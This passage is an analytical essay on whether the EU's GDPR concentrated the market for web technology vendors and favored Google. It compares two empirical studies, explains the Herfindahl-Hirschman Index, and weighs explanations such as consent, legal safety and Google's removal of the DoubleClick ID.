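# Did GDPR concentrate the market for web technology and favor Google?

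## Web technology vendors, GDPR and the meaning of concentration

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) is a privacy law that the European Union adopted on 27 April 2016 and that regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018. It applies to hospitals, shops and employers as much as to internet companies, but some economic research on it studies what economists call web technology vendors, the outside companies whose services websites load into a visitor's browser to sell ads, count visitors, or host videos and fonts. Google is the largest of these vendors.

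Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) and Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, 2022) found that websites used fewer vendors once GDPR enforcement began, and that Google lost less than the other vendors. Three increasingly broad claims rest on this evidence: that the vendor market became more concentrated, that GDPR favored Google, and that regulation entrenches leading companies. Judging these claims requires knowing what the researchers could count and being careful with the word "concentration", because a market can become more concentrated while every company in it is losing customers.

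### How a website's vendors can be seen from outside

When someone opens a news site, the browser first asks the site's own server for the page. The server returns text and instructions, and some of the instructions usually send the browser to other companies' servers to fetch a script, an image or an ad. A third-party domain is an address that the browser contacts while loading the page but that does not belong to the website.

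Google Analytics, a typical case, counts a site's visitors and reports where they came from and what they did there. A site that uses it adds a few lines of code to its pages, which make every visitor's browser contact google-analytics.com. Peukert and colleagues give the example of the technology news site TechCrunch, whose page sends the browser to both google-analytics.com and wordpress.com. Visitors don't see this happen, but the browser cannot contact Google's server without revealing its IP address, the number to which the server sends its reply. A vendor's server may also send back a third-party cookie, a small file that it stores in the browser. The cookie lets the vendor recognize the same machine later, even if the IP address has changed, and a vendor present on many sites can use it to follow one person from site to site.

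All of this traffic passes through the visitor's browser, so anyone who opens the page can log it. Johnson and colleagues logged it with webxray, a program that opens a site's homepage in Chrome and records every third-party domain the browser contacts. A request to google-analytics.com shows that the site uses Google Analytics, and one to demdex.net shows that it uses Adobe Audience Manager, a competitor. The program doesn't click on anything, including consent banners, so it records the vendors that load before a visitor has agreed to anything. France's privacy regulator, CNIL, audits websites in much the same way.

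Economists rarely get this opportunity, because in most industries an outsider cannot find out which supplier serves which customer, let alone for tens of thousands of customers at regular intervals. Just before GDPR enforcement began, the websites that Johnson and colleagues scanned used an average of 14.5 vendors, about half of which set a third-party cookie. The median was nine vendors, and one site used 199.

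To turn a log of domains into a list of vendors, researchers need a directory that matches domains to companies, since one company can use several domains. Google's advertising business, for example, uses both doubleclick.net and 2mdn.net. Researchers also need a directory, which may be the same one, that sorts vendors by purpose. These directories have gaps. The one that Johnson and colleagues used gave a purpose for 58.1% of the 383,384 website-vendor ties (each tie is one website using one vendor) in their first scan. Peukert and colleagues could name the company behind only 1,890 of about 64,000 domains, and they treated every other domain as a separate firm. This gap is less serious than the counts suggest, because the unmatched domains served an average of 8.4 websites each, compared with about 1,248 for the matched ones.

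A more serious limit is that the logs record which vendors a website uses, but not how much it pays them or what they do with the data.

### What GDPR changed for websites

GDPR applies to vendors when they handle personal data, which the European Union (2016) defined in Article 4 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The article lists online identifiers among the things that can identify someone, and the definition covers IP addresses and cookie identifiers. Since a browser cannot contact a vendor without sending an IP address, practically every vendor on a page handles some personal data, even one that only supplies fonts. EU lawmakers are now negotiating amendments to GDPR, but the member states agreed in October 2026 to push for keeping this definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

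GDPR requires organizations to have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. European regulators have maintained that consent is the most suitable ground for websites and their vendors. Under the law, a visitor consents by opting in after a notice that lists the purposes of the processing and every third party involved. Another EU rule had required consent for cookies since 2009, but GDPR covers personal data of any kind, however a vendor collects it.

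Besides its rules on consent, GDPR has a principle of data minimization, under which an organization may collect only the personal data it needs for its legitimate purposes. A website can move in that direction by removing vendors from its pages, but a drop in the number of vendors is only indirect evidence that less data is flowing. Peukert and colleagues point out that it shows only that there are fewer contacts through which data could pass.

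GDPR's penalties gave websites a reason to comply. Under the earlier national laws, the maximum fine ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. Under GDPR it is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. Because turnover is counted worldwide, a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €400 million even if Europeans account for a small share of its business.

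A website also cannot leave the problem to its vendors. It must tell visitors that it passes their data on and make sure that its vendors comply with the law, and it may share legal responsibility when one of them does not. Visitors can then sue the website for damage that the vendor caused. Each vendor therefore adds to the website's legal risk, regardless of what the vendor charges. A website can reduce this risk by dropping some of its vendors, and which ones websites choose to drop can affect the structure of the vendor market.

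### Concentration, market size and market power

Concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market. Measuring it requires market shares, which depend on what is counted. Neither research team could observe revenue, the obvious choice. Johnson and colleagues instead calculated a vendor's share by dividing its reach, the number of websites that use it, by the total number of ties between websites and vendors in the market. They defend this choice by citing the 2010 US merger guidelines, which recommend counting units sold where a cheap product can replace an expensive one, because a new and much cheaper service may hurt its rivals badly while earning little itself.

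A vendor can reach most websites and still have a low market share. Before GDPR, Google's advertising platform reached 78.3% of websites but had only 14.5% of the advertising market. Websites that carry ads often use several ad vendors at once to raise their income, and each link between a website and a vendor counts toward the total used to calculate market share.

The standard summary of market shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. One squares each company's share in percent and adds up the results:

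HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Here s₁ is the share of the first company, s₂ the share of the second, and N the number of companies. The index approaches zero when a market has very many small companies and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. For companies of equal size, the index is 10,000 divided by their number, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal companies and an HHI of 146 to about 68.

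Suppose three vendors, A, B and C, have 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 ties. Their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, so the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Then a privacy law comes into force and websites start dropping vendors.

| | Ties of A, B and C (thousands) | All ties (thousands) | Market shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50, 30, 20 | 100 | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |
| Every vendor loses a tenth | 45, 27, 18 | 90 | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |
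| The smaller vendors lose more | 45, 22.5, 10 | 77.5 | 58.1, 29.0, 12.9 | about 4,380 |

If every vendor loses a tenth of its customers, the market shrinks but the HHI does not change. If A loses a tenth, B a quarter and C half, the HHI rises by about 580 points. A loses the same 5,000 customers in both cases, and its share rises in the second only because the other vendors lose a larger proportion of theirs. In general, a company gains share in a shrinking market whenever its percentage loss is smaller than the market's. This relative gain may help A a good deal later, but its immediate position is that it has fewer customers than before.

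So the HHI does not measure the size of a market. It also does not measure market power, the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals without losing business over it. The *2010 Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (2010), issued by the two agencies that share enforcement of US competition law, describe a merger as enhancing market power if it is likely to lead companies to raise prices, cut output, innovate less or otherwise harm customers because competition restrains them less. High concentration can be a warning sign of market power, and some economic models, such as Cournot's model of companies that compete by choosing how much to produce, link the two directly. But a vendor with 70% of all ties has little power over its customers if they can replace it in an afternoon by changing a few lines of code. Even a vendor with a modest share may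 have a lot of power if its rivals depend on something it controls. Johnson and colleagues had no data on pricing or other conduct, so they restricted their analysis to market structure.

The level of the HHI also depends heavily on how the market and the vendors are defined. Johnson and colleagues found an HHI of 146 before GDPR when they put all vendors in a single market. For advertising alone it was 348, and for audience measurement, where Google Analytics dominates, it was 4,116. Peukert and colleagues also put all vendors in one market but found an HHI of 951. Most of the difference between 146 and 951 comes from how the two studies count Google. Johnson and colleagues treat Google Analytics, Google's advertising platform and its other services as separate vendors in that calculation, whereas Peukert and colleagues combine all of Google's domains. This gives Google a share of nearly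 30%, which alone adds about 880 points to the HHI. The two levels are therefore not comparable, and even the changes should be compared with care.

### When a market counts as highly concentrated

US competition authorities use the HHI to decide which mergers to scrutinize, and their thresholds are now commonly used to judge other changes in a market. The current thresholds date from December 2023. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI exceeds 1,800, and a rise of more than 100 points is significant. A merger that meets both conditions is presumed illegal, though the companies can rebut the presumption. The same presumption applies if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and gives the merged company over 30% of the market. The authorities consider a market with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated, according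 to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares, so a company with 10% of the market that buys one with 5% adds exactly 100 points.

These guidelines stayed in effect after the change of government in Washington. FTC chairman Ferguson (2025) confirmed in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff, that they remain in effect until the agencies adopt a revision. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a report by the industry group ACT, still described them as in place in June 2026.

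Johnson and colleagues wrote before the change and used the looser 2010 thresholds. A market then counted as highly concentrated only above 2,500 points, and the presumption against a merger required a rise of more than 200, according to *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. By the 2010 standard, every vendor category in their data except advertising and hosting was highly concentrated before GDPR. By today's standard, hosting, at 1,892 points, was highly concentrated too, and advertising was the only exception.

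Percentage changes in concentration can mislead because they depend on the starting level. A 25% rise from 200 is 50 points, half of what the authorities would call significant in a merger, while a 5% rise from 4,000 is 200 points.

Johnson and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2023) scanned 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018, using a connection that made each visit appear to come from France. Peukert and colleagues (*Marketing Science*, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 as a US visitor would have seen them. They took their data from HTTP Archive, a public project that regularly loads about half a million homepages.

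## Whether concentration rose, and whether GDPR caused it

Johnson and colleagues built their sample from 31 lists: the 2,000 most visited websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. The lists overlap heavily, so they yielded about 28,000 different sites. On average, 75% of a site's traffic came from the EU. The team first scanned the sites on 23 and 24 May 2018, the last two days before enforcement, and scanned them again between 25 and 28 May. For each later scan, they compared every site with its own first scan and averaged the differences. This method captures changes in the days around the deadline well, but with only one scan before it, they could not tell whether vendor use was already rising or falling.

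Peukert and colleagues had 21 snapshots from the year before the deadline and 12 from the six months after it, so they could see the earlier trend. They fitted one straight line to the earlier snapshots and another to the later ones, and took the gap between the lines at the deadline as the immediate change. They followed website hosts (addresses such as www.example.com) and counted the third-party domains each one contacted. The drawback is that HTTP Archive loads its pages from California, not Europe.

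### The fall in vendor use

In the scans from France, the average site went from 14.5 vendors to 12.4 within a week of the deadline, a fall of 14% to 15%. About three quarters of that fall had happened by the scan of 25 to 28 May. The number of advertising vendors per site fell the most, by 24%, from 4.4 to 3.3. The numbers of hosting, audience measurement and social media vendors fell by 10% to 12%. The only category to grow was privacy compliance, whose vendors supply consent notices and similar tools, and hardly any sites used one. Of the 361 vendors that had served more than 100 sites, 93% lost customers, and the median loss was 13%.

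Peukert and colleagues found smaller falls. They sorted the hosts by the location of the company behind each website and whether the site had an EU audience. They inferred both from company and domain records, languages, country endings such as .fr, and traffic rankings, so the sorting is approximate.

| Company | Audience | Does GDPR apply? | Hosts | Change in third-party domains | Change in domains that set a cookie |
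|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | 21,527 | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | 7,600 | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | 12,973 | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | 68,567 | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The average fall in third-party domains, weighted by the number of hosts, is about 3.7%, a quarter of the fall in the scans from France. The fall in the last row is surprising because GDPR gives these websites no legal reason to change anything. Peukert and colleagues see it as an example of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide, for instance because running two versions of a service costs more than running one.

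### The rise in concentration

With all vendors treated as one market, the HHI in the scans from France rose 17% in a week, from 146 to 171. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2023, gives the same headline figures of 15% for vendor use and 17% for concentration. Peukert and colleagues estimated that the HHI rose 1.7%, or 16 points from a base of 951. Their estimate uses only 37 snapshots, and its margin of error puts the rise between roughly 3 and 29 points.

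No website chooses between a font library and an ad exchange, so an index for all vendors together doesn't describe a market in which companies actually compete. Johnson and colleagues therefore also calculated the HHI for each category:

| Category | Change in vendors per site | HHI before | HHI a week after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 | 436 | +88 |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 | 1,936 | +44 |
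| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 | 4,355 | +239 |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 | 4,412 | +161 |
| Design optimization | −10.5% | 2,874 | 2,861 | −13 |
| Security | −17.7% | 8,926 | 9,722 | +796 |
| Native ads (styled like articles) | −14.6% | 4,229 | 4,024 | −205 |
| Customer service chat | −9.7% | 6,408 | 6,119 | −289 |
| Privacy compliance | +22.9% | 3,925 | 4,116 | +191 |

Concentration rose in all of the first four categories, which hold 94% of the ties that the team could categorize. Advertising had by far the largest percentage rise, 25%, but it started from such a low level that the rise was 88 points, below the 100 that US authorities consider significant in a merger. Concentration in audience measurement and social media rose by only 6% and 4%, but these markets were already highly concentrated, so both rises exceeded 100 points. Under the current guidelines, US authorities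 would presume a merger with those effects to be illegal. The jump in security matters less because the category has three vendors and few sites use them.

Concentration fell in three small categories, although websites dropped vendors there too. In native ads, for example, they often dropped the leader, Taboola. Only 23 sites that had used both Taboola and a competitor dropped one of the two, and five of those sites kept Taboola.

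Other ways of measuring concentration also show an overall rise. When Johnson and colleagues gave every website equal weight and split that weight equally among its vendors, the HHI rose by 19%. It rose by 17% when they weighted sites by traffic, and by 22% when they used a different directory to identify and classify the vendors.

### Why one estimate is ten times the other

The two studies likely differ because of how they treat Google. Johnson and colleagues count its services as separate vendors, while Peukert and colleagues combine them. This accounts for most of the difference between the starting concentration levels of 146 and 951.

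It does not explain why the rises differ so much, however. In the scans from France, Google's services together went from 28.8% of all ties to 31.9%. In the California data, Google's combined share went from 29.68% to 29.95%. Squaring these shares gives Google's contribution to the HHI if both studies treat it as one company:

Scans from France: 31.9² − 28.8² ≈ 1,018 − 829 ≈ 188 points

California data: 29.95² − 29.68² ≈ 897 − 881 ≈ 16 points

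Counting Google the same way in both studies therefore widens the disagreement. The original rises of 25 and 16 points look close only because the studies count Google differently. With Google combined, the HHI in the scans from France would have risen by a little over 20%, still more than the published 17%. Google's share rose by 3.1 percentage points in one dataset and by 0.27 in the other, and that difference still needs explaining.

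The visitor's location probably accounts for part of this. Johnson and colleagues scanned the sites in their sample from both France and the United States once, 11 weeks after the deadline. The US visitor encountered 1.37 more vendors per site, and 3.57 more on sites that get most of their traffic from outside the EU. A crawler in California would miss many of the cuts these sites made only for Europeans. But the team had no US scan from before the deadline, so some of the difference may predate GDPR. For example, an American newspaper may always have loaded more ad vendors for its American readers.

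There is also evidence against location as the explanation. An earlier draft of Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues' paper, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (2020), used records from WhoTracks.me, a project that collects data from real users' browsers. On 775 websites, vendor use fell by 16.7% for users in the EU and 16.6% for users in the United States, close to the 15% in the scans from France. But the sample is small and contains only one month from before GDPR, so this evidence is not conclusive.

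GDPR's legal scope explains little of the gap between the estimates, which is more than 15 percentage points. About 62% of the hosts in the California data fall outside that scope and dilute the average. But when Peukert and colleagues calculated the HHI separately by audience in the draft, it rose by 26 points from 911, or 2.9%, for websites with EU audiences. Leaving out the other websites therefore raises the estimate by about one percentage point. The draft sorts websites somewhat differently from the published paper.

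The samples also differ in site popularity. The median site ranks around 58,000th in the world in the scans from France and around 159,000th in the California data. It is hard to tell how much this matters because the two teams seem to disagree about which sites reacted most. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with larger audiences made deeper cuts, while Peukert and colleagues found that most of the change came from sites outside the world's top 1,000. Some of this disagreement may come from the units, since Johnson and colleagues counted vendors and Peukert and colleagues estimated percentage changes. A large site that goes from 40 vendors to 36 drops four, or 10%, while a small site that goes from five to four drops one, or 20%. The HHI depends on the number of ties, so deep cuts at large sites would move it more.

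Finally, the scans from France compare the eve of the deadline with one week later, when vendor use was at its lowest and the HHI at its highest for the year. A straight line fitted through six months of data understates such a brief change. But Peukert and colleagues also compared 1 May with 1 June, exactly a week after the deadline, and found broadly similar falls in vendor use. They report this check only for vendor use, so the straight line may still have hidden part of the rise in concentration.

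The most likely main reasons are therefore the visitor's location and the choice of websites, and the published results cannot separate the two. To judge the effect on Europeans, I would give more weight to the scans from France, because they record what a website loads for someone GDPR protects. The California data are better for measuring how far the change spread worldwide, and they show only a slight rise in concentration.

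### Whether GDPR was the cause

Neither study had a clean control group of websites that GDPR left untouched but that otherwise resembled the rest. The law covers foreign websites that target people in the EU, and the fall among websites outside its scope suggests that some followed it voluntarily. These websites still provide a rough lower bound on GDPR's effect. If their 2.2% fall had nothing to do with GDPR, subtracting it from the 7.6% fall for EU companies with EU audiences leaves an effect of 5.4 percentage points. If GDPR caused their fall, 5.4 points understates the effect.

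The timing is the best evidence that GDPR was the cause. Websites made most of their cuts in vendor use within days of a deadline the EU had set two years earlier, and Johnson and colleagues saw no comparable change during the rest of 2018. There is also no sign that vendor use was already falling. It had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, and WhoTracks.me data on 1,322 of the sites in the scans from France show almost no change between March and April 2018. Peukert and colleagues also ran a placebo test using 25 May 2017 as the date, and found a rise of 0.7% for websites with EU audiences and a fall of 0.2% for the others.

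Two other events of 2018 might have led websites to drop vendors. On 17 March, news reports revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of Facebook users. Peukert and colleagues plotted requests to Facebook separately and found that they fell somewhat after the scandal, but much more after 25 May. Requests to other vendors also fell in late May. Then, in September and October, the Safari and Firefox browsers strengthened their tracking protection. This may help explain a further drop in third-party cookies that autumn, but it came too late to explain the drop in May.

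Peukert and colleagues looked at piracy websites, which already ignore copyright law and so should have little reason to fear a privacy regulator. They found no statistically significant change, but with only 57 sites, the test can't distinguish no reaction from a small one. The estimate was a fall of 2.8%, slightly more than the fall among all websites outside GDPR's scope.

The fall could also be an illusion if websites kept their vendors but the scans stopped seeing them. Johnson and colleagues considered several ways this could happen:

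- **Waiting for consent.** A site that loads its vendors only after the visitor clicks "OK" would seem to have dropped them. But sites with a consent tool were no more likely than before to load no vendors at all, and vendor use followed a similar path on sites without such a tool.
- **Blocking Europeans.** The *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times* shut out EU visitors, and their counts fell from 55 and 63 vendors to one. The team found only 42 blocking sites in its sample, too few to matter.
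- **Moving ad auctions to servers.** Some websites were beginning to run ad auctions on a server, where a browser scan cannot see the bidders. That shift was gradual, whereas the number of ad vendors dropped overnight and then began to rise again.

Vendors leaving Europe cannot explain the fall either. Several mobile advertising companies announced that they would leave, but the largest vendor to disappear from the scans had served only 78 sites.

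The differences between websites also fit GDPR as the cause. Eleven weeks after the deadline, sites with no EU visitors had cut about one vendor on average, while sites that got up to 10% of their traffic from the EU had cut 2.8. Sites with mostly European visitors cut fewer than this second group. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a site with few European visitors risks as large a fine as one with many but earns less from those visitors. Peukert and colleagues also found that vendors whose privacy policies already disclosed collecting personal data lost about 6% of their websites relative to other vendors.

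Most of these checks concern vendor use, so the evidence that GDPR raised concentration is less direct. But both teams calculate concentration from the same records of vendor use, and in the scans from France it rose as vendor use fell. In the draft by Peukert and colleagues, the rise was significant only for websites with EU audiences. It is hard to think of another reason so many websites would drop mainly smaller vendors in the same week. The evidence that GDPR caused the rise is weaker for later months, because vendor use had been growing before GDPR and nobody knows how it would have developed without the law.

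## Whether Google was favored, and by what route

When GDPR enforcement began, Google lost a smaller proportion of its customers than its competitors did, so its market share rose. GDPR therefore favored Google relative to its rivals, even though fewer websites used Google than before. There is little sign that lawmakers wanted this result. GDPR's maximum fines grow with a company's turnover, and Peukert and colleagues point out that in 2012 the European Commission was promoting the future law partly for its benefits to competition. France's privacy regulator fined Google €100 million in December 2020 and €150 million in January 2022 over cookies.

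### Fewer websites, a larger share

In their scans from France, Johnson and colleagues measured how many websites used the leading services just before the deadline and one week after it:

| Service | Sites using it before | Sites using it a week after | Proportion of sites lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Analytics | 78.3% | 72.0% | 8.0% |
| Google's ad platform | 62.8% | 57.2% | 8.9% |
| Google APIs (code for building web pages) | 55.6% | 50.9% | 8.5% |
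| Facebook | 49.8% | 45.0% | 9.6% |

All vendors together lost about 14% of their ties that week, and advertising vendors lost 24%. Google's ad platform lost about 9% of its websites, a much smaller share than its direct competitors lost. Elsewhere in the paper, Johnson and colleagues put the ad platform's reach before GDPR at 78.3%, but that appears to be a mistake, because 78.3% is the figure for Google Analytics. A reach of 62.8% fits their other results. Sites used 4.35 ad vendors on average and Google's platform held 14.5% of those ties, which works out to 0.63 ties per site, or about 63% of sites.

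A vendor can lose websites without losing income. Johnson and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* article suggesting, based on company filings, that Google's and Facebook's revenue grew faster than Europe's digital ad market in 2018. But much of that revenue comes from ads on the two companies' own services, such as Google Search, so this growth is weak evidence about the vendor market.

Google and Facebook account for the whole rise in concentration. When both are removed and market shares are recalculated for the remaining vendors, the HHI falls from 46.0 to 43.2. Removing only Google leaves a rise of 3.4%, so Facebook contributed too, although its share of all ties rose only from 3.4% to 3.6%. Peukert and colleagues found no rise once Google was removed. The HHI for the other vendors started at 70 and fell by 0.3, well within the margin of error.

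Johnson and colleagues also compared vendors head to head. They looked at websites that had used both a category's leading vendor and a competitor before the deadline and then dropped one of the two, and counted how often the websites kept the leader. Websites kept Google's ad platform in 98.9% of these cases, Google Analytics in 93.5%, Facebook in 87.2% and Google APIs in 74.3%. If websites had chosen at random, each figure would be about 50%.

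The 98.9% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two vendors often do different jobs. The advertising category includes ad exchanges, tools for buying ads and companies that trade in audience data. Google's platform includes the ad server, the software that decides which ad fills each space on the page. A website with ten ad vendors can drop one with little effect, but replacing the ad server means rebuilding the way it sells ads. The figure also has no benchmark, because Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before GDPR. They could not calculate how often websites kept Google in an ordinary week, and it may always have been nearly every time.

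### Google's share by market

Peukert and colleagues found that the small rise in Google's overall share in the California data combined gains in some markets with losses in others:

| Market | Google's share before | Change in Google's share (points) | Change in use of Google | Change in use of the average other vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 | −1.7% | −2.6% |
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 | −4.0% | −4.6% |
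| Content delivery | 70.6% | −0.4 | −2.3% | −0.3% |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 | −1.2% | −0.2% |

Across all markets, use of Google fell by about 2.5%, but Google's share rose because the other vendors together lost a larger percentage. The published shares imply that their combined loss was nearly 4%. The last column needs to be read with care because it reflects the average other vendor, which is tiny. Use of that average vendor did not change, and most of the combined loss must have fallen on vendors with more customers.

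Peukert and colleagues report all of Google's changes as highly statistically significant, with standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) as small as 0.00000000000000001. These standard errors say almost nothing about how certain the changes are. The researchers computed them with a method that treats each company as one independent unit, or cluster:

Var(b) = (X′X)⁻¹ (Σ X_g′u_g u_g′X_g) (X′X)⁻¹

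Here b is the set of estimates, X_g contains the explanatory variables for company g, and u_g contains its errors, the gaps between its actual figures and the fitted line. The sum in the middle runs over all companies. Google is the only company in its group, and the regression gives it its own starting level, trends before and after the deadline, and jump between them. Least squares always fits the line so that the errors, multiplied by each of the variables used to fit it and added up, equal zero. X_g′u_g is therefore zero for Google whatever its data look like, and the tiny numbers that remain are computer rounding errors.

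The estimated changes may still be correct, but the significance tests can't show whether they exceed normal fluctuations in Google's share. A better check would estimate the same jump at many other dates and see how often Google's share moved as much. For now, the French scans provide the best support. In them, the ad platform's share of its category rose by 2.9 points and that of Google Analytics by 2.1. The evidence on content delivery is mixed. Google APIs gained 0.4 points in the French hosting category, which covers similar services, while Google's combined share fell by the same amount in the California data.

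Google's gains in both datasets are clearest in advertising and analytics, where vendors depend on personal data. Johnson and colleagues also found that, across all vendor types, concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data (those that set cookies or needed a user ID to work) and by 6% among the rest. The gap is smaller in absolute terms, 36 points against 28, because the second group was much more concentrated to begin with.

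### Users' consent

Researchers have proposed four routes through which GDPR could have helped Google, and the vendor counts can properly test only the one involving users' consent. In 2015, Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker argued that rules requiring consent can help large companies because they can obtain it more easily. People may agree more readily to a name they know, and a company with many services can cover them all with one request. A website that has to list its vendors would then have a reason to keep the list short and the names familiar.

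If concentration rose because visitors more readily consented to vendors they recognized, it should have risen more at websites that used a consent tool. Johnson and colleagues found such a tool on 14.4% of their sites. Concentration rose by about 25 points in both groups, from 126.2 to 151.2 at sites with the tool and from 151.6 to 176.7 at the others. They also cite an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular EU websites, in which no site named its vendors on the first consent screen and few did on the second, so most visitors never saw a list on which a familiar name could have helped.

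The comparison is imperfect because websites chose whether to install a tool, and the directory that detected the tools could miss custom-made ones. But the scans never clicked on a consent banner, so visitors' refusals cannot have produced the rise. Consent therefore explains little of the change in the first week, when most websites loaded their vendors without waiting for an answer. It could matter more on websites that do wait. It could also have helped Google in a way that vendor counts don't measure. Peukert and colleagues point out that most people have used some Google service, so Google can ask nearly everyone for consent directly and apply it across its products.

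### Safer vendors, better vendors and data inside one company

Because GDPR can make websites share responsibility for their vendors' violations, a website may prefer vendors that look legally safe. Peukert and colleagues suggest that large vendors appeal to websites because they have more resources to deal with legal challenges. Johnson and colleagues add that a large vendor may draw regulators' attention away from the website. They also suggest that Google may simply have had the better product. A website that has to cut vendors will drop the ones it values least, whether it is responding to GDPR, saving money or speeding up its pages.

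The head-to-head results fit both explanations equally well. Telling them apart would require data on prices, quality or what websites knew about each vendor's compliance, which neither team had. Some evidence suggests that websites did not simply treat size as a sign of safety. If they had, the larger of the remaining vendors should have gained on the smaller ones, but concentration among them fell. This evidence is only suggestive, because advertising vendors had the largest losses and some of the larger remaining companies were advertising vendors. Peukert and colleagues list AppNexus and LiveRamp, for example, among the five companies that lost the most market share.

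Using Google also took extra work for a cautious website. In 2018, Google and Facebook stayed out of the advertising industry's shared system for passing on users' consent choices, so websites had to send each of them a separate signal. Websites kept Google anyway, which suggests that they valued its services highly or could not easily replace them.

Peukert and colleagues also argue that GDPR made it less risky to use data inside one company than to share it between companies. A company that keeps data in-house can manage consent centrally and avoids the duties and liability of passing it on. Google sells ads, measures audiences and runs some of the internet's most popular services, so it can combine a lot of data without involving other companies.

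This is a plausible advantage for Google, but it is less clear why it would lead a website to keep Google Analytics and drop a competitor, since both come from outside companies. The advantage appears when a website needs several services, because getting four from Google means dealing with one company instead of four. One could test this by checking whether websites that already used several Google services were especially likely to keep them, or whether websites replaced separate vendors with Google's versions. Neither paper reports such a test, and the scans cannot follow data that companies exchange directly between their servers.

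### Google's reading of the law

The remaining explanation is that Google used GDPR to restrict its rivals. In *GDPR Myopia*, Geradin, Karanikioti and Katsifis (2021) argue that the law gave large platforms a way to harm competitors by withholding data those competitors need. They want regulators to limit GDPR's side effects on competition without weakening the law. In *Response to Interim Report*, Geradin and Katsifis (2020) disclosed that they had consulted on issues including online advertising for several publishers, which have a stake in the matter, though they wrote that response independently.

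The clearest example of such a restriction involves the DoubleClick ID, an encrypted code that identified a user in the log files Google gave to advertisers. Advertisers could use these files to analyze their campaigns with another company's software. On 27 April 2018, Google announced that it would remove the IDs from the files for European users from 25 May. Adobe told customers in *GDPR's impact on Actionable Log Files* (2018) that Audience Manager, which competes with Google Analytics, could no longer use the files after the change. Also in April, YouTube moved to block outside companies from serving ads on its site in the EU, according to AdExchanger's *How we got here*. Google steered advertisers toward Ads Data Hub, its own service for combining their data with Google's.

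A Google spokesperson said in MediaPost's *Google Becoming Gatekeeper Of Data With DoubleClick ID Restrictions* that the company restricted the IDs to protect users. Google gave the same reason in *Important changes to Data Transfer*, while conceding that the changes "may be disruptive". GDPR gave Google some reason to act, since an encrypted ID can still be personal data and Google needs a legal ground to share it. But GDPR allows sharing with consent, so removing the IDs for every European user was arguably more than the law required.

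Google's plans also applied outside Europe. In January 2017 it announced that YouTube would stop accepting most outside measurement tools worldwide from 21 May 2018, according to Google's *Helping advertisers comply with the GDPR & AADC*. It also planned to remove the DoubleClick ID outside Europe, though Digiday reported that it kept postponing this. The head of Thunder, an independent ad server, complained to Digiday that Google was citing GDPR for a ban that would extend to countries where the law does not apply. However, this may simply be another example of the Brussels effect.

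Vendor counts can't measure how much any of this helped Google. The IDs disappeared on the day enforcement began, so comparing the weeks before and after can't separate the two effects. Google may also have caused some of the cuts that look like websites' own decisions. To prepare for GDPR, it let publishers choose which advertising companies could serve and measure ads to Europeans through its systems. For publishers that made no choice, Google applied its own list of commonly used companies. If a vendor wasn't on that list, its code could disappear from a page without the website choosing to remove it, and a scan would still record the website as having dropped it.

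Competition authorities have found that Google abused its power in advertising technology, but mostly on grounds other than GDPR. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2021) announced an investigation that included Google's limits on access to user data, and it named the DoubleClick ID. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025) announced a penalty for favoring Google's own services. The Commission found two abuses, both involving Google's ad exchange, AdX. For example, Google's ad server gave AdX the bid it had to beat in advance, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU fines Google €2.95 billion for ad breaches*. The Commission dated this conduct back to at least 2014, four years before GDPR enforcement began. Google called the fine unjustified and said it would appeal, according to Tamsut's *European Commission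 fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case* (2025).

A US court also ruled against Google for tying its ad server to its exchange and for auction rules that disadvantaged competitors, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026). In September 2026 the judge declined to break up the business, and *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) treats a European breakup as an open question. The two cases make it more believable that Google would use a privacy law against its rivals, but the abuses in them do not depend on GDPR.

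## Whether the evidence shows that regulation entrenches incumbents

A company is entrenched when it has made a lasting gain that makes it harder for rivals to displace it. Google's larger market share in the week after the deadline does not show this by itself. To conclude from GDPR that regulation entrenches incumbents, one has to accept four premises:

1. Google's relative gain lasted.
2. A larger share of website-vendor ties gave Google more market power.
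3. Regulation as such caused the gain, not the way the EU designed or enforced this particular law.
4. Other laws, such as those on AI, would work the same way.

### How long the gain lasted

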